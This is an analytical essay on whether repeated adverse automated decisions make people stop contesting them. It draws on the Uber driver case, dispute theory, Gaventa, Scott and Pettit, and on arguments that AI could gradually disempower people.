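# Do People Stop Contesting Algorithmic Decisions? Adaptation to Automated Control and the Erosion of Resistance

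## What is claimed, and how it could be tested

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes alone, or that a human approves with little review. Between 2018 and 2022, the ride-hailing company Uber used software in Europe that suspended drivers from its app when it detected signs of fraud, such as a detour that raised the fare, or when their customer ratings dropped too low. Suspended drivers could not earn money through Uber. The Dutch data protection authority found that no human took part in these decisions, according to its French counterpart, the CNIL, in *Automated decisions* (2026).

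In 2020 a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. Uber has since stopped the practice and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It also told Reuters that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

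The claim is that repeated exposure to adverse automated decisions makes people stop contesting them. Contesting, in the broad sense, covers any attempt to change a decision or the system behind it, by appeal, complaint, lawsuit, strike, protest or vote. The claim applies well beyond taxi apps, because landlords, employers, courts, insurers, police and social media platforms all make decisions with such systems, according to *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The stakes are highest under concentrated control, where a few organisations set the rules for many people with few alternatives. The claim is also relevant to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

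The claim is true only if people contest algorithmic decisions less over time and exposure to such decisions causes the decline by making them less willing to object. If people are as willing to object as before but no longer know about the decisions, or no longer have the means to contest them, the decline has another cause.

### From harm to challenge

Most harms never lead to a complaint, and this was true long before software made many decisions. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the path from harm to complaint into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means recognising that an experience has injured you. The paper's example is shipyard workers who installed insulation. They took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and asbestosis became a ground for compensation only once they saw their condition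 as a problem. Blaming means holding a person or organisation at fault, in this case the employer or the maker of the insulation. Claiming means telling that party and asking for a remedy. If the other side refuses, or stalls in a way that feels like refusal, the claim becomes a dispute.

Felstiner and colleagues argued that most people drop out early, before they have said anything to the party responsible, and that naming may matter more than any later step. They also drew on research about how people assign causes. People who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to complain even if they do. Customer ratings seem well suited to encourage this kind of self-blame, since a driver with a low score may well think the passengers were right.

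They define a grievance as a sense of being wronged together with a belief that something might be done about it, however unlikely. By that definition, a driver who is furious but certain that nothing can be done has no grievance, and would look much the same as a driver who never felt wronged. This is a problem here because the present question requires telling those two drivers apart. An early response to the framework, *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, objected that the three stages blur into one another and that many injuries nobody perceives will never be recorded. Both points are fair, but the stages are still useful for counting where people drop out, as long as nobody treats them as a strict sequence.

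Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, describes a comparable sequence for AI decisions. In the ideal case, a person learns of a harmful decision, asks for an explanation, considers whether a challenge is warranted, and argues for a different outcome. The system may respond with a justification, and then someone adjudicates. Diakopoulos illustrates the difference between explanation and justification with a bank that refuses a loan. The explanation is that the applicant's debts are too high relative to income, and the justification is that making the loan would breach the bank's responsible-lending policy. The applicant can dispute the explanation by showing that the bank has the wrong figures, or dispute the justification by arguing that a fair-lending norm should override the policy.

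This adds to the older scheme mainly by showing how much depends on the operator. The shipyard worker could at least point to the condition of his own lungs as evidence, whereas a loan applicant may be able to learn what happened, and why, only from the bank that refused the loan. Drawing on a study of dozens of real cases, Diakopoulos reports that uncooperative operators deny responsibility, play down the harm, restrict the channels for complaint, withhold information or delay. This is one reason groups do better than individuals. An association filed for the Uber drivers, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped them seek the data behind the decisions.

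### A worked example

Some invented numbers show why the final count of challenges reveals so little. Suppose a system makes 1,000 wrong decisions in a year. The people affected notice 80% of them. They judge 60% of those to be wrong, blame someone who could answer for it in 50% of the remaining cases, and mount a challenge in 40% of the cases still left. The number of challenges is then

1,000 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 96.

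Suppose the operator stops notifying people, and they spot only 40% of the wrong decisions. Challenges drop to 48, although nobody's attitude has changed. A real decline in people's willingness to challenge decisions, with the last share falling from 40% to 20%, would also reduce the total to 48.

| Step | At the start | Notice halves | Willingness halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
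| People notice | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| They judge the decision wrong | 480 | 240 | 480 |
| They blame someone who could answer for it | 240 | 120 | 240 |
| They challenge it | 96 | 48 | 48 |

An agency that counts only the appeals it receives has only the figure in the bottom row, so it cannot tell whether the second or third column of numbers describes its situation. The total would also halve if each of the four shares shrank by about a sixth, and a small survey could easily miss all four changes.

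The arithmetic holds only if the later shares stay the same when notice falls, and they may not. If the people who still find out are the most alert or the most harmed, they will probably challenge more often than the average person did before, so the total will fall by less than half.

### Why people stay silent

At least seven explanations fit a person who receives an adverse decision and does nothing. They differ in what else an observer should find.

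| Explanation | The silent person's position | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Thinks the decision is right | Audits find few errors, and outsiders with the same facts agree with the outcome |
| Ignorance | Does not know about the decision, its source or the right to appeal | Contesting rises soon after people receive this information |
| Cost | Objects and might win, but cannot spare the time or money, or fears retaliation | Contesting rises when an appeal becomes cheaper or safer, while opinions stay the same |
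| No route of appeal | Objects and would act, but no one will hear the case | A new route brings a wave of challenges; until then people quit, protest or go to the press |
| Resignation | Still objects, but no longer acts because action seems useless | Objection holds steady in surveys while belief in success falls; news of a victory brings people back |
| Rationalization | Has come to see an imposed situation as better than they would otherwise judge it | Approval rises once the system becomes unavoidable, and does not rise among similar people who still have a choice |
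| Habituation | Reacts less with each repetition | The reaction weakens as decisions accumulate, and recovers after a pause or a change |

In everyday speech, "getting used to it" covers the last three rows and sometimes the first. Strictly, habituation means only that a response weakens as something is repeated, and the response can recover when that thing changes or stops. A driver might shrug at her fourth suspension. If a year then passes without suspensions and the fifth makes her as angry as the first did, her response had habituated. If she was angry all along and had merely stopped writing to the company, she was resigned. A resigned driver may start contesting decisions again when a colleague wins, but a driver who has persuaded herself that the system is fair no longer has a grievance to pursue.

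A single observation rarely shows why people do not complain. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme in which a woman told how police had strip-searched her over a routine traffic citation, and how she had won damages. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. Satisfaction cannot explain their earlier silence. Felstiner and colleagues favour shame as the explanation, but ignorance of the law or a belief that nobody ever wins against the police could also explain it. The broadcast would have countered all three, so the calls do not show which had kept the women silent.

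Cost and resignation are especially easy to confuse, since both concern whether a challenge is worth the trouble. A rough rule is that a person contests when

*p* × *G* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of success as the person sees it, *G* is what they would gain and *c* is what the attempt would cost them. A driver who has lost €400 in earnings, and who would spend €60 worth of time on an appeal, should go ahead if she thinks her chance is better than 15%. Cost works through *c* and resignation through *p*. If she puts her chance at 10% and stays silent, everything turns on the true figure. Should half of such appeals succeed, her pessimism is a mistake, and better information could correct it. Should one in ten succeed, she has read the situation accurately and the fault lies with the appeal system. So a researcher who wants to study resignation needs the actual success rate as well as the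 survey answers, and health insurance is one field where appeal records supply it.

The law partly determines whether people can appeal an automated decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was at issue in the Uber case, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It permits them when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that under the contract and consent exceptions people have a right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* grants a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision, but no right of appeal. Both articles stand as of December 2026,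 but neither is quite settled. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but under the amended timetable in its *Article 113*, the rules that classify systems in areas such as employment and essential services as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 therefore probably covers few decisions before then. The European Commission has also proposed to rewrite Article 22, which the campaign group EDRi (2026) regards as a move away from prohibition. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

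### A low rate and a falling rate

The contest rate is the share of adverse decisions that people formally challenge in a given period. Showing that it has declined requires at least two measurements, of the same kind of decision and with the same definition of a challenge. Writers who worry about lost resistance often cite a low rate, but Felstiner and colleagues were already describing low rates in 1981 and asking why Americans were so reluctant to make claims. If people have always let most wrongs pass, a low rate today doesn't show that they have adapted.

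Even a clear fall in the rate of challenges may not mean that resistance has weakened. Suppose people challenge 96 of 10,000 adverse decisions in one year and 144 of 30,000 a few years later. The rate has halved, from 0.96% to 0.48%, while the number of challenges has grown by half. Whether resistance has weakened depends on why most of the extra 20,000 decisions went unchallenged. If most of them were correct or trivial, it has not. The rate can also fall because the group has changed. If 20 of 100 drivers contest every suspension and the rest never do, the loss of ten who contest lowers the share from 20% to 11%, although no driver has changed their behaviour. Changes in the law can also affect the rate. Rijo notes that since 5 February 2026 the United Kingdom has permitted most significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, in place of its version of Article 22. A British series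 that runs across that date would partly measure the effect of the new statute.

Counts of complaints and counts of decisions rarely cover the same people and issues, as in the Uber case. A contest rate cannot be calculated from the 171 complainants and the 126 drivers who lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The 171 were all French, and their complaint also covered data transfers and missing information, while the 126 were spread across Europe and do not include anyone suspended for suspected fraud.

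A trend over calendar years is also only indirect evidence about exposure. The claim is about how a fifth adverse decision affects a person differently from the first, so testing it means comparing people with different histories at the same time or, better, following the same people over time. The evidence Felstiner and colleagues could find on past experience came entirely from lawyers and courts, and it was mixed. Among new members of a prepaid legal plan, those who had consulted a lawyer before were more likely to use the plan. In small claims courts, people with more experience of the court supported it less, whether they had won or lost. Neither finding is decisive, since the first may only show that some people are more inclined to call a lawyer, and the second concerns attitudes, which do not necessarily determine what people do next time. Felstiner and colleagues concluded that research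 on disputes had to follow people over time.

A study of automated decisions could track people through successive adverse decisions in a system where auditors had identified the wrong ones. It would record separately whether each person noticed the error, objected to it, knew whom to blame and acted. If, among people who noticed the error and knew whom to blame, the share who act stays the same from the first wrong decision to the fifth, then repeated exposure has not reduced their readiness to act, even if the operator receives few appeals.

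## Political theories of why people stop resisting

The sociologist Charles Tilly asked why people comply, rather than resist continually, when domination so regularly hurts them. His list of possible answers, reprinted in *Power* (Lukes, 2005), includes secret rebellion, getting something in return, failure to see one's own interests, force, inertia, and the burden of resisting. The last item is "all of the above", and Lukes agrees with it. For this report, the important difference among these answers is whether they describe people who would object if they safely could or people who no longer want to.

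### Custom and comfort

Around 1548 Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student, asked how one man can rule a nation that could stop obeying him. He argued in the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (English translation, 1942) that a tyrant has only the eyes, hands and soldiers his subjects lend him, so they would not need to fight him. His explanation for their obedience was that "custom becomes the first reason for voluntary servitude". The first generation submits to force, but their children have known nothing else and obey without regret. La Boétie compares them to people born during a long night, who would not miss the sun unless somebody told them about it.

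By this argument, a society could become more obedient without anyone changing their mind, because people who remember freedom die and are replaced by people who never had it. The natural test is therefore to compare people who have known an alternative with people who have not, rather than to follow one person through repeated bad decisions.

The historian Barrington Moore, whom Lukes quotes, objected to treating custom as an explanation, because customs do not persist by themselves. In every generation somebody has to teach them, reward those who follow them and punish those who don't, and usually somebody profits from doing so. La Boétie partly recognised this later in the essay, where he describes half a dozen favourites who profit from the tyrant, six hundred who profit from the favourites, and six thousand below those. These people obey because they profit, so their obedience should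 end when the profits do. The political scientist Adam Przeworski has similarly explained workers' acceptance of capitalism. They consent as long as they can act as if they will improve their material position within it, and beyond certain limits they stop consenting.

In the 1840 volume of *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville feared a gentler kind of rule, in which a democratic government looks after its citizens' safety and pleasures and covers their lives with small, intricate rules. Each rule is too petty to be worth fighting, so sensible people comply every day. In time they lose the habit of acting for themselves or with others. They still vote, but people who have given up running their own affairs are unlikely to choose good leaders. Tocqueville thought obedience in a few important matters was less dangerous, because people have to submit only occasionally and can exercise their own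 will the rest of the time.

Tocqueville was describing a possible future and had no evidence that it would arrive. He added a different kind of loss to La Boétie's account. The citizens he imagined may dislike the rules but no longer know how to organise against them, and removing the ruler would not restore that skill. As remedies he proposed voluntary associations, a free press and independent courts, which keep people in practice or act for those too weak to act alone.

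### When people can leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a firm or organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment that delays exit and so gives people more time to use voice.

Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which performed badly even though lorries competed with them over long distances. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have made the most trouble had they stayed, switched to lorries. The railways could survive on public money without them. Complaints can therefore stop simply because the people who would make them have left.

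Hirschman expected more voice when people cannot leave, since it is the only response left. That runs against the idea that concentrated control makes people quiet. But he also thought a complaint has more force when the person making it could leave, so a monopoly's customers may have good reason to complain but little prospect of being heard. If they do fall silent, explaining why requires adding to his theory an account of how failure affects people.

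### Power over what people want

Lukes wrote his account of power to challenge political scientists who measured power by who won disputed decisions. Robert Dahl, the best known of them, had studied New Haven in the 1950s by recording whose proposals won. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that this method misses anyone powerful enough to keep a dispute off the agenda. They still held that an observer who can find no grievance, open or hidden, must presume that people agree with how things are.

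Lukes rejected that presumption. In his view, the most effective power stops people from forming grievances "by shaping their perceptions, cognitions and preferences". People may be unable to imagine an alternative to the existing order, or they may think it natural or even value it. Treating the absence of a grievance as proof of agreement rules out manipulated agreement by definition.

It is hard to show that silent people would otherwise have objected. Lukes relies on a study by Matthew Crenson of air pollution in Gary, Indiana, a town that US Steel had built. For years nobody raised the issue, and the company had to do almost nothing to keep it that way. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree the pollution was terrible and then do nothing. Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that dirty air was less likely to become an issue where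 industry had a reputation for power. This is good evidence that power can keep people quiet about a subject, but weaker evidence about what they wanted, since the residents of Gary may have hated the smoke all along and seen no point in mentioning it. Lukes places the study on the borderline between control of the agenda and control of desires.

An example from the economist Amartya Sen bears more directly on desires. In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, a survey asked widows and widowers about their health. Only 2.5% of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of the widowers, although women were worse off in health and nutrition. Sen concluded that deprived people can learn to bear a burden so well that they overlook it. This may be right, but a widow who felt ill might also have thought it improper to complain to an official, and we can't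 tell which explanation is right from a single survey answer.

The philosopher Jon Elster accepted that people adjust their desires to what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. But he doubted that rulers play much part in this, because the adjustment happens inside the person and a ruler who tried to produce it would probably fail. Lukes answered that power can shape desires without anyone intending it. Their disagreement is largely about who is responsible, but the adjustment matters to whether people stop objecting, whoever causes it. Psychologists have since looked for it in experiments on rules that people cannot escape.

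### Defeat in an Appalachian valley

John Gaventa, whom Lukes supervised, looked for these processes in the Clear Fork Valley, a poor coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. One London company, the American Association, owned about 85% of the land there, and more than 2.2 million tons of coal a year left its property, according to Facing South's *In Appalachia*. In *Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa, 1980), he asked why people in such a place, where one would expect an uprising, were quiescent, or at least seemed to be. Quiescence here means the absence of open protest among people who have grounds for it.

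His explanation begins with an open fight that the weaker side loses. The winners gain more of the resources that helped them win, such as land, jobs, houses and friends in local office. They can use these to make the next fight harder to start, for instance by evicting a spokesman or making sure no official takes up the complaint. After several defeats, people expect to lose and stop trying. The powerful can then hold their position with very little effort and put the resources they save into patronage, or into newspapers and schools that present the arrangement as normal.

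The last step is a change in how the defeated see their situation. Gaventa drew on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who held that people come to understand their situation partly by acting on it and arguing about it with each other. Those who no longer take part lose that chance, and they may become fatalistic, blame themselves, or adopt the opinions of the people who beat them. By then they no longer have a grievance to suppress. So a person who at first kept quiet to avoid the consequences of speaking up becomes resigned, and then moves to something like rationalization. Each stage makes the next more likely, which is why Gaventa wrote that "power is accumulative by nature".

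The valley's history fits this order of events. Between 1929 and 1933 the miners rebelled, and the coal operators and local authorities put the rebellion down. That revolt counts against the idea that mountain people were simply passive by culture. Four decades later, Gaventa found residents who had serious complaints about their union and the local elite but did not raise them. They voted for conservative candidates in local elections and, within the United Mine Workers, opposed a reform movement whose demands closely resembled their own grievances.

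Revolt, defeat and silence came in the order the theory predicts, but this is only one valley, and a lot else happened in those forty years. Mines across Appalachia replaced men with machines, and many families moved north to find work. If the most combative miners were among those who left, the valley would have grown quieter, as Hirschman's argument would predict, even if nobody there had lost heart.

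Jeremy Seekings, who applied Gaventa's ideas to South African townships, reads him as explaining the valley's silence mainly by rational caution. His *Powerlessness and Politics* summarises Gaventa's argument that the valley's people depended on the elite for their livelihood, saw little chance of winning and had a great deal to lose. The elite rarely had to punish anyone, because everyone knew that it could. On this reading, people could have stayed silent without any change in what they wanted. The votes are the best evidence that fear was not the whole explanation, because it is harder to punish a person for a ballot than for a speech. Even so, a miner might have voted for the old leadership because he feared that the whole district would suffer if it lost.

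Later events also suggest that the grievances had persisted. Two large community organisations formed in the region, one in each state, and fought destructive mining and unequal taxation. According to *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (Gaventa, 2018), both grew out of activists' research into who owned the land. If a list of landowners and their tax bills could rouse residents, some of them had probably lacked facts and allies more than a sense of injustice. Gaventa's theory allows for such a recovery, but the more easily resistance returns, the less his final step is needed to explain why people had not resisted earlier.

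### Scott's objection

The political scientist James C. Scott thought that Gaventa and Lukes had mistaken outward compliance for real acceptance. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he distinguished the public transcript, which is what subordinates say and do in front of the powerful, from the hidden transcript, which is what they say among themselves. The book opens with an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who bows deeply to the great lord and silently farts. Slaves, serfs and untouchables had good reasons to look content in public, but in the slave quarters or the tavern they told jokes and stories in which the master came off badly.

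They also acted on these opinions in ways that were hard to detect. In an essay on everyday forms of resistance, Scott counts foot-dragging and dissimulation as politics, although nobody declares them openly and no organisation directs them. Workers quietly get round the systems that manage them in similar ways. An observer who looks only for petitions and strikes will miss this resistance and report that people have given in.

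Scott had a more direct argument against the idea that defeat leads to acceptance. Slave and peasant revolts were fairly common, and almost all failed. If failure taught people hopelessness, the revolts should have died out. He thought the rebels were, if anything, too optimistic, and that the real puzzle was why they so often overestimated their chances. This is a serious problem for Gaventa but not a fatal one, because historians write about the villages that revolted and have little evidence about those that lost once and never tried again.

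Lukes replied that Scott had picked his cases from societies where coercion was obvious. Scott himself says that open coercion tends to prevent genuine acceptance, because people know why they are obeying. Acceptance should be more common where the pressure is mild or hard to see, and Scott says much less about such places. Lukes also asks, "What about all the unwise peasants?" Some people may defer sincerely, and the same person may resent a landlord at one time and defend the social order at another.

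Gaventa later partly conceded Scott's point. In *Beyond the prepositions* (2020), he writes that when he returned to the valley he found dozens of examples of resistance that he had not observed before, or that had emerged since. Resistance that he overlooked in the 1970s supports Scott, but resistance that began afterwards is compatible with an earlier period of real submission. He also warns against reading too much into national elections. About 80% of voters in the valley's four counties, once Democratic union country, chose Donald Trump in 2016, while local groups in the same region were fighting coal companies.

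Between 1977 and 1984, there were few open confrontations in the townships Seekings studied around Pretoria and Johannesburg, and the townships looked quiet to the government. But residents ran their own courts to keep the police out of their disputes, and lobbied councillors over their grievances. A few years earlier, a headmaster in Soweto had ignored an order to teach in Afrikaans and got away with it. Seekings agrees with Gaventa that people avoided confrontation because they could lose their jobs or houses. But he finds that they chose other kinds of struggle, where Gaventa saw inaction. Township residents had more opportunity to do this than people in the valley Gaventa studied, because the state had never fully controlled the townships and relied on local councillors who had interests of their own.

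### What would decide between them

Scott and Gaventa both expect people to be silent in public, so more records of that silence would not help decide between them. The best evidence would be private conversations, recorded by someone people trust while the danger still lasts. If Scott is right, people will complain in these conversations, in detail, about the same things year after year. If Gaventa's last step has taken place, they will have little to say on the subject even to friends, or will blame themselves.

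Moments when the danger lifts also provide evidence, and Lukes recommends studying such "abnormal times". He mentions how Czechs reacted when controls loosened in 1968, though he grants that this kind of evidence is never conclusive. Timing would help distinguish people who had been hiding their opinions from people who had lost their grievance. The first group should come forward within days or weeks, with demands they have evidently discussed before, while the second would first need to hear from others that things could be different. But a slow start would not prove Gaventa right, since people might reasonably wait to see whether the danger had passed.

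Following the same people over time, as Felstiner and colleagues urged, would help here too, provided they could answer in confidence. Gaventa predicts that after repeated defeats people lose hope first and their sense of wrong later. Scott predicts that the sense of wrong survives. Neither had such data, and without it both theories are a little too easy to defend. A supporter of Scott can read any obedience as pretence, and a supporter of Gaventa can read any contentment as a product of power. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, raised the second problem as early as 1963, objecting that analysts who assign people "real" interests can never be proved wrong.

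The answer would matter in practice because if people no longer feel wronged, they won't use a new complaints office, even a safe one, and the people in charge will take the lack of complaints as proof that everyone is satisfied.

### Is the loss of contesting a harm in itself?

Silence may conceal suffering, but the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even when nobody treats them badly. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to take the other's interests or opinions into account, even if they never interfere. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably for decades but is still unfree, because the master could end that comfort at any time.

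In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit illustrates this with Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but under the law of the time he could forbid almost all of it. Pettit concludes that Nora is not free, and that a more indulgent Torvald would not make her free, because she would still lack the standing to challenge him and have the challenge count.

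He applies the same test to governments. Every state interferes with its citizens, for example by taxing them, but it need not dominate them if they can effectively contest what it does. This requires decisions based on reasons people can dispute, channels for doing so, and a body that gives objections a proper hearing and can change the result. Taking these away harms people even if every later decision happens to be good.

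Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two philosophers who defend a rival view of freedom, reply that the probability of interference should count. If Torvald is almost certain never to interfere, then Nora has nearly all the freedom of an unmarried woman, and it seems odd to class her with the wife of a tyrant. Pettit's answer extends Isaiah Berlin's argument that a prisoner cannot become free by ceasing to want to leave the cell. Pettit adds that a prisoner cannot become free by charming the guard either, because in both cases the prisoner has adjusted while the guard's power is unchanged. This argument about the guard is persuasive. Living under a reliably kind power may still be better than living under a cruel one, but Pettit can accept this and still deny that it is freedom.

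Pettit cares about whether people *can* contest a decision, so a population that never appeals may still be fully free if its courts work. This leaves room for the objection that people who stop contesting a good system are behaving reasonably. If the decisions are nearly always right, a person who checks every one is wasting time, and a theorist who laments people's silence seems to want them to quarrel for the sake of it.

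The objection is sound for any one person, but it is weaker when everyone follows the same advice, because people know that the system is good partly through the challenges that others bring. Suppose an appeals body hears 500 cases a year and finds a mistake in 10% of them. If the decisions get worse and that share doubles, successful appeals rise from 50 to 100 a year, and somebody will notice. If only five people appeal each year, the expected number rises from one every two years to one a year, and probably nobody will notice. People can then keep trusting the system after the facts that justified their trust have changed. Disuse also does harm of the kind Tocqueville described, since lawyers, associations and ordinary citizens forget how to bring a challenge that they have not needed for twenty years.

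Regular independent audits could catch the errors without anyone having to complain, which would address the worry about declining quality. They would satisfy Pettit only if the people affected could also force the auditors to look at their case and force the authority to correct it.

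## Arguments that AI will weaken resistance to a few controllers

The coal operators in Gaventa's valley could evict a miner, but they still needed miners, and La Boétie's tyrant needed his subjects' cooperation. Several recent writers argue that AI could end this dependence, or could make decisions so hard to understand and so easy to accept that few people would object.

These arguments concern three changes. People may lose the will to resist because they come to prefer the system's decisions to their own. They may lose the ability to resist because they no longer understand the decisions or because the police stop them before they can act. Or they may resist as hard as before, but without effect. Strikes, for example, would become rare if workers were content, if the government banned unions, or if employers could carry on without the strikers, but workers would have adapted only in the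 first case.

### Decisions that people cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do about those decisions. Officials may still take part. In a tax office, software might choose people to audit only when an official asks, or issue court summonses by itself while an official watches and can step in. Danaher is more concerned that people cannot understand why such systems do what they do than that the systems collect data in secret.

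The argument builds on one by the political philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund starts from the premise that we should judge public decision procedures by whether they reach good outcomes, and that some outcomes are good whatever procedure produced them. He adds that in any society some people are better than others at identifying these outcomes. Procedures are then more likely to be legitimate when those people hold most or all of the authority, so legitimacy seems to require rule by an elite. Estlund regards this conclusion as a threat. He rejects it because a government owes the people it coerces reasons they can understand and accept.

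Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts. Governments adopt them because they are faster and more accurate than officials, and the trouble then follows in three steps:

1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for either.
3. Reliance on these systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

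Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf space is free, so unrelated products sit side by side. This saves space, but workers cannot find anything unless the software plots their route. They know what the system is for, but no human could keep track of how it works. Danaher expects public decision-making to go the same way, starting with software that is fairly easy to follow.

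The second premise is the most open to doubt, since governments could insist on software that people can understand. Danaher thinks this is possible in principle but very hard. Companies protect their code as a trade secret, and agencies hide theirs so that nobody can game it. Programmers often cannot explain the rules that their machine-learning systems learn. New programs also run on top of old ones, so understanding one program is not enough. One could also object that the programmers are the real rulers. Danaher replies that programmers may also stop understanding the systems, and that rule by programmers would raise Estlund's problem again.

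All this concerns legitimacy. The further claim that people cannot contest a decision they don't understand is weaker than it looks. A patient can sue over an operation she could not explain, provided an expert testifies for her, and the Uber drivers complained while they were still trying to get the data behind their suspensions. Opacity makes a challenge more expensive and shifts the work to experts and associations, but it doesn't rule the challenge out.

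Danaher also doubts that people should always resist. Algorithms can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and they might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has suggested that some of the unease about automation comes from privileged people who expect human officials to favour them. Danaher does not endorse this, but if automated decisions are better than human ones, some people will leave them uncontested because they are satisfied.

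People inside institutions may also lose the ability to object. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that each time an institution bypasses human judgement, it becomes less able to contest the next decision. The setting is a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Information systems draw attention to dramatic short-term crises, and institutions come under pressure to respond quickly. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. Analysts who study slow-building risks leave or move to emergency work. Elections continue and officials still approve decisions, but eventually nobody has the expertise to challenge what the AI recommends.

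Sahoo expresses the decline as

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − *δD*ₜ − *αU*ₜ),

where *C* is the institution's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations, *D* is the share of decisions it makes without human deliberation, and *U* is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. An institution that delegates half its decisions and never uses its capacity to contest them loses 13% of that capacity a year, or about half in five years. If it delegates just as much but keeps in practice, it loses 4% a year and still has about 82% after five years. With these numbers, disuse does more damage than delegation, which is close to what Tocqueville feared.

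The numbers deserve little trust. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise. To support the figure for disuse, Sahoo cites, among other works, a paper on verbal short-term memory that, according to its title, finds no decay over time. The forecast that recovery becomes infeasible after about 18 years, or about 25 with formal channels for contesting decisions, is therefore best read as an illustration.

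The underlying idea is still reasonable and testable. Sahoo proposes tracking how often humans challenge AI recommendations, and treats a falling rate as a sign that capacity is eroding. A falling rate alone could equally mean that the recommendations have improved. It would be more convincing evidence of erosion if audits showed a steady error rate over the same years and experts were also leaving their posts sooner, which is another of Sahoo's proposed indicators. Sahoo also warns that an appeals channel can make matters worse, because people feel reassured when the institution registers their objections, even though other AI systems review those objections and almost none succeed.

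### Protest without leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that does not depend on people understanding or caring less. It distinguishes two ways in which people keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with what they want. People do this explicitly through deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and implicitly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues believe the implicit way may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

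States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. That reason weakens if AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue. Deliberate resistance, such as striking, also becomes less effective. If a warehouse strike costs the owner €100,000 a day, the same strike might cost €10,000 a day once machines do 90% of the work, so the owner could hold out ten times as long for the same loss. This can happen without anyone planning it, because firms and states that keep humans in charge risk falling behind competitors that don't.

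The nearest existing case is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil money or similar income rather than on taxes. Kulveit and colleagues write that such governments depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and that their citizens take less part in politics. They think sharing out the profits of AI would not solve the problem, since citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

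The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but it has counterexamples. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet governments court them because they vote. So laws and elections can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Neither example can show whether that protection would last if almost nobody's labour were needed, because Norway already had many taxpayers when it found oil, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire.

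If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would at first protest as much as before but lose more often. Some would presumably notice and give up, as Gaventa's theory predicts, and their resignation would then show up in surveys. That resignation would result from their lost leverage, so a campaign to raise their spirits would do little to help them.

Governments may also prevent protest from starting. Police and soldiers come from the population they control, and they can refuse to act against it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated forces would remove this check, and that AI surveillance would let a state predict unrest and suppress it early. These are warnings about the future, but there is related evidence from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared government contracts for facial recognition with records of local unrest. They found that unrest led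 local governments to buy more of the technology, and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

That is evidence of prevention, which does not require people to adapt. People who know that a camera can identify them may stay at home but remain as angry as before. The researchers counted incidents of unrest but did not measure opinions, so they could not show whether some residents had also come to accept the situation.

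### One refusal repeated everywhere

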